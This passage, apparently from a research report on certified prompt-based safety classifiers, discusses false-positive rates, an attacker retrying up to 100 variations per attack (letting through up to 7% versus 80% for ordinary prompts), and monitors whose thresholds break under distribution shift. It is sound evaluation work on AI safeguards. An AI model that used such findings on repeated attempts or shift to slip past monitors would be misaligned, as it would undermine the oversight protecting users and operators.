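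These error rates are far from what the invented provider needs for blocking. Some prompts blocked none of the 77 legitimate test items in the smaller dataset, but that result is consistent with an FPR as high as 3.8%, which would mean 380,000 false positives a day. Blocking 14% of legitimate items would be tolerable only in a second stage that sees little traffic, or where a false positive does very little harm.

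Jawad and colleagues also let an attacker try up to 100 variations of each of 30 attacks. The prompt certified at 10% let through at most 7% of the attacks, while prompts from two ordinary optimisers let through 80%. The guarantee does not cover repeated attempts. Because the test used only 30 attacks, the true figure for the certified prompt could be about 20%.

Both guarantees assume that future items come from the same distribution as the sample, which may not be true in deployment. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, thresholds that flag 1% of WildChat messages flag between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from another public collection. With 10,000 messages, sampling error alone would rarely leave the true rate above 1.2%, so a larger WildChat sample would not have revealed the problem.
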